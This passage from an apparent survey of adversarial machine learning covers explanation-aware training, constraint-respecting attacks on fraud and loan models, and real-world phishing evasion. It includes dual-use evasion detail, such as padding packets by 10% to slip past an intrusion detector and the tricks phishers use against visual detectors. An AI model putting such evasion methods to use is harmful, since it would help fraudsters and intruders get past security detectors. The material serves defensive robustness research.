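Another approach is to train the model against attacks on its explanations. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that such training made heatmaps on MNIST much more stable, with little effect on classification accuracy.

Hahnemann and colleagues extended PGD training, TRADES and MART to train on examples that also attack the heatmap. The extended versions add a penalty when the heatmap moves away from the one the original network gave for the clean image. Without this penalty, a network could keep its heatmap stable by showing the same one for every input. The table gives clean accuracy and training time per epoch, with the extended versions trained on attacks that change the prediction and draw a square in the heatmap. The original networks had about 92% clean accuracy.

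| Method | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, extended | Seconds, standard | Seconds, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 76.1% | 77.8% | 91 | 607 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 81.4% | 96 | 589 |
| MART | 74.6% | 80.4% | 95 | 606 |

The extended versions required about six times as much computation and were slightly more accurate on clean images, but they gave less protection. When an attacker tried to turn the heatmap into a square without changing the prediction, the success rate was 0% against all three standard methods, although their training included no attacks on heatmaps. The extended versions of PGD training and MART failed against this attack. Two earlier defences designed to stabilise explanations also failed, and their accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples was less than 10%.

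Adversarial training does not, however, make a detector based on heatmaps effective. One of the extended networks, trained with PGD on ordinary adversarial examples, had 41.0% accuracy under an ordinary attack and 27.9% under the attack that preserved the heatmap. Accuracy was probably lower under the second attack because it chose the target class better. The average squared difference between heatmaps was 0.018 over all images, so the heatmap can hardly have changed on most of the images where this attack succeeded.

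Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that explanation-aware training currently brings little or no benefit over standard adversarial training, and say the reason is unclear. Tuning may be part of the reason. The standard methods trained for ten epochs and the extended ones for about three to six, and the search for good settings failed for two of the three extended methods on attacks that left the prediction unchanged. The experiments also cover only one explanation method and one small network, a ResNet-20, because the full set took about 16,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

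## Gradient attacks under real-world constraints

FGSM and PGD change the numbers that a model receives. An attacker facing a deployed model has to submit a file, a loan application or network traffic, and software then computes those numbers from it. Gradient attacks therefore make many changes that no real submission could produce.

### A worked example with network traffic

Suppose an intrusion detector scores a network flow (a series of packets between two machines) using its packet count, total bytes and average packet size. A malicious flow has 100 packets and 50,000 bytes, so its average packet size is 500 bytes. The detector's suspicion score rises by 1 point for every 1% added to the total bytes. It falls by 1 point for every 1% added to the packet count and by 2 points for every 1% added to the average packet size. The flow scores 5 points above the alarm threshold, and the attacker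 may change each feature by up to 10%.

FGSM raises the packet count to 110, lowers the byte total to 45,000 and raises the average packet size to 550 bytes, which cuts the score by 40 points. But 45,000 bytes in 110 packets give an average of 409, so no such flow can exist. If the attacker sends 110 packets with 45,000 bytes, the average falls 18% below its original value and the score rises by about 16 points.

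The attacker can evade the detector by padding every packet by 10%. The flow then has 100 packets, 55,000 bytes and an average packet size of 550 bytes, so its score falls by 10 points and it passes. Padding also leaves the malicious content intact, while cutting 5,000 bytes might damage it. A tester who discards the impossible record might miss this attack and conclude that the detector is safe.

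The US standards body NIST (2025) also notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, tend to produce infeasible examples when applied to security data.

### One attack under different rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the treatment of such rules changes a robustness result. They trained a small neural network on public datasets of payments and loans and attacked it with CAPGD, a form of PGD adapted to tables. The attack took ten steps with ε = 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. The network, the test records and the budget stayed the same throughout. Only the handling of the rules varied:

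- The attack ignores the rules.
- The attack ignores the rules, and the testers discard invalid records afterwards.
- The attack repairs the record after every step. In a stricter version, it also leaves alone any field that a real attacker could not influence, such as a credit bureau's records.

On loans from Lending Club, the main repair concerns the monthly payment, which must equal

payment = P · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

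where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months requires a payment of $332. After each step, the attack recalculates the payment from the other three values. On a dataset of online card payments, IEEE-CIS, the repair ensures that a card is not partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

The table gives the average number of valid attacks that changed the network's prediction. It also gives the PR-AUC, which measures how well the network ranks bad cases above good ones when bad cases are rare. Without an attack, the network scored 0.308 on the loans and 0.433 on the payments, compared with about 0.20 and 0.035 for a random ranking.

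| Treatment of the rules | Loans: valid successes | Loans: PR-AUC | Payments: valid successes | Payments: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| Invalid records discarded | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0.0 | 0.433 |
| Repair at each step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repair, attacker's own fields only | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

An attack that keeps records valid succeeds on more than 2,800 of roughly 26,800 test loans and leaves the loan model's ranking worse than random. Discarding invalid records instead leaves about four successful attacks, which makes the model look almost untouched. The scores after discarding are also misleading. No attacked payment was valid, so there was nothing left to score, yet the reported 0.433 is exactly the score on unaltered payments. The testers seem to have put the original records back.

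Restricting the attacker raised the number of valid successes on the loans. Without the restriction, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but 27% of those records broke some other rule. With it, all the records were valid, and the attack changed just as many predictions. The loan model relies on features that borrowers control, so the restriction did not make the attack less effective. On the payments, the restriction removed nearly all the successes, which suggests that the model there relies mostly on information the attacker can't control.

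The payment results may still understate the danger. Card type is stored as a 1 for the actual type and a 0 for each of the others. With ε = 0.1, the original type always keeps the highest value, so the repair restores it. The attack therefore can't switch to another card type, although a fraudster with several stolen cards can.

A model that is truly robust in the whole ε box is also robust to valid attacks, which all lie inside it. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tables, nevertheless warns that ignoring the rules for valid records overestimates robustness. Both can be true because a search that ignores the rules can produce only invalid records. If only valid records count, the attack then looks weak and the model looks more robust than it is.

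The choice of method can also change which model looks best. When Zeng and colleagues ran the black-box Square Attack on the online payments without enforcing the rules, the neural network ranked first and the tree-based XGBoost last. Discarding invalid records reversed that order. The researchers did not run a version of Square Attack that follows the rules, so neither ranking shows which model would be hardest for a realistic attacker to fool.

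Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network under the strictest attack. It raised the PR-AUC on the loans from 0.105 to 0.316, while clipping extreme values made no difference. On the payments, the gain from 0.412 to 0.453 is not much larger than the variation between the three runs. The defended network's score on the loans is slightly higher than the undefended network's score on clean data. Training may have improved the model's ordinary performance, or the attack may have made defaults easier to recognise. The latter seems to have happened in the credit-scoring grid of Niewzwaag and colleagues, whose attacks were also limited to features that applicants can change.

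### From raw transactions to engineered features

Many fraud detectors use features computed from several transactions, such as the number of payments a card has made in the last 24 hours. An attack on the model's inputs could change that count directly from 5 to 12, but a fraudster would have to make or move seven payments, which would change many other features.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, that changes the raw transaction and works out the effect on everything computed from it. For example, if payments on a card total 1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of 100, halving that payment reduces the total to 1,150. The effect of changing a payment's time is harder to work out, because different payments then fall inside the hour. The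 method estimates those effects with lookup tables and small prediction models instead of recomputing them.

They also replaced ε with a cost to the fraudster, based partly on interviews with experts. On a scale of 0 to 100, faking a location costs 4, changing the amount costs up to 26, and switching to a different card costs 49. At each step, the attack tries the available changes and keeps the one that lowers the fraud score most, as long as the total cost stays within a limit. The attack doesn't use gradients because the detector consists of decision trees. Each round of training applies the attack to a share of the fraudulent payments (5% in the final models) and then updates the detector. The rounds repeat until performance stops changing.

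The data covered about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% of the fraud detector's performance. The strongest attacks reduced the ordinary detector to random guessing. On unaltered payments, the adversarially trained detectors performed 4–7% worse than the ordinary one.

This is better evidence about fraud than a test with a uniform ε, but the same kind of search generated the attacks for both training and testing, so a fraudster with a different strategy might do more damage. Melo and colleagues also did not compare their method with training that changes the computed features directly. The experiment therefore shows the overall benefit of adversarial training, but not how much of it comes from applying attacks to the raw data and recomputing the features.

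### Evidence from real attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use much simpler methods than researchers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then studied a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, according to the researchers' slides, although NIST gives the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team published 100 pages that did seem designed to evade it. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images, among other tricks.

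The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so an attack that left it confident that a page was harmless would not have reached the analysts. The analysts also can't tell from the look of a page how its maker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same pages as evidence that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. The two works differ mostly on what counts as adversarial. Both describe attackers altering pages to fool detectors, but neither shows that the attackers use gradients.

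Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported similar findings in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and examined 6,000 detection failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the login form that a detector looks for, while others had imitated harmless logos or made simple changes such as recolouring a logo. Small perturbations that the researchers added to logos also fooled detectors, and those that fooled one detector often fooled others. These detectors therefore have the weakness that gradient attacks exploit, even if attackers have easier options.

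Similarly, NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Working systems also limit what an attacker can learn. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see a network intrusion detector's gradients nor query it, and that blind changes to traffic are the most practical attack. These are reasons to expect few gradient attacks, but they do not show how many occur.

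In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, as researchers usually do, leaves out the time an attacker spends.

### What surveys of practitioners show

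Surveys mostly measure awareness of attacks, not their frequency. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals recruited through a cybersecurity conference and a university alumni platform. Respondents with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning had no significant link with concern. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample of 12, a reported share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

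The earlier studies that Kakkad and colleagues cite are larger but still small. One covered 28 organisations, and two others had 72 and 21 participants. These studies found that many practitioners lacked the skills to secure their models or knew little about the threats. In a 2022 survey cited by *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, 28.7% of machine-learning practitioners reported knowing about adversarial machine learning. Teams that don't know about these attacks are unlikely to detect them, so low awareness doesn't show that attacks are rare.

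### NIST on adversarial training

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy lists three kinds of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It states that training against stronger attacks produces more resilient models, though adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires more computation. It describes building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate as still an open problem.

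On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and defences against them, and is open for comment until December 18.

### The case for worst-case tests

White-box tests can be useful even if few attackers have gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Past incidents are weak evidence about future attacks. Attackers can also do without the model's own gradients. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and researchers evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker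 without gradients would run much the same search as one with them, but pick candidate changes at random.

However, a white-box test measures the worst case only within its perturbation budget. Removing a login form or cropping a logo changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so high robust accuracy under PGD does not show that a model can withstand the tactics Ji and colleagues found.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at detecting ordinary fraud. Suppose it lowers the share of ordinary fraud that a bank detects by 5 percentage points and raises the share of altered fraud it detects by 25. The bank then catches more fraud overall only if altered cases make up more than a sixth of all fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to consider such losses when they decide which attacks to defend against, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited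 knowledge, who are more common. But the share of altered cases can change. If attackers choose the cheapest method that works, as they argue, better protection against simple tricks could make gradient attacks more common.
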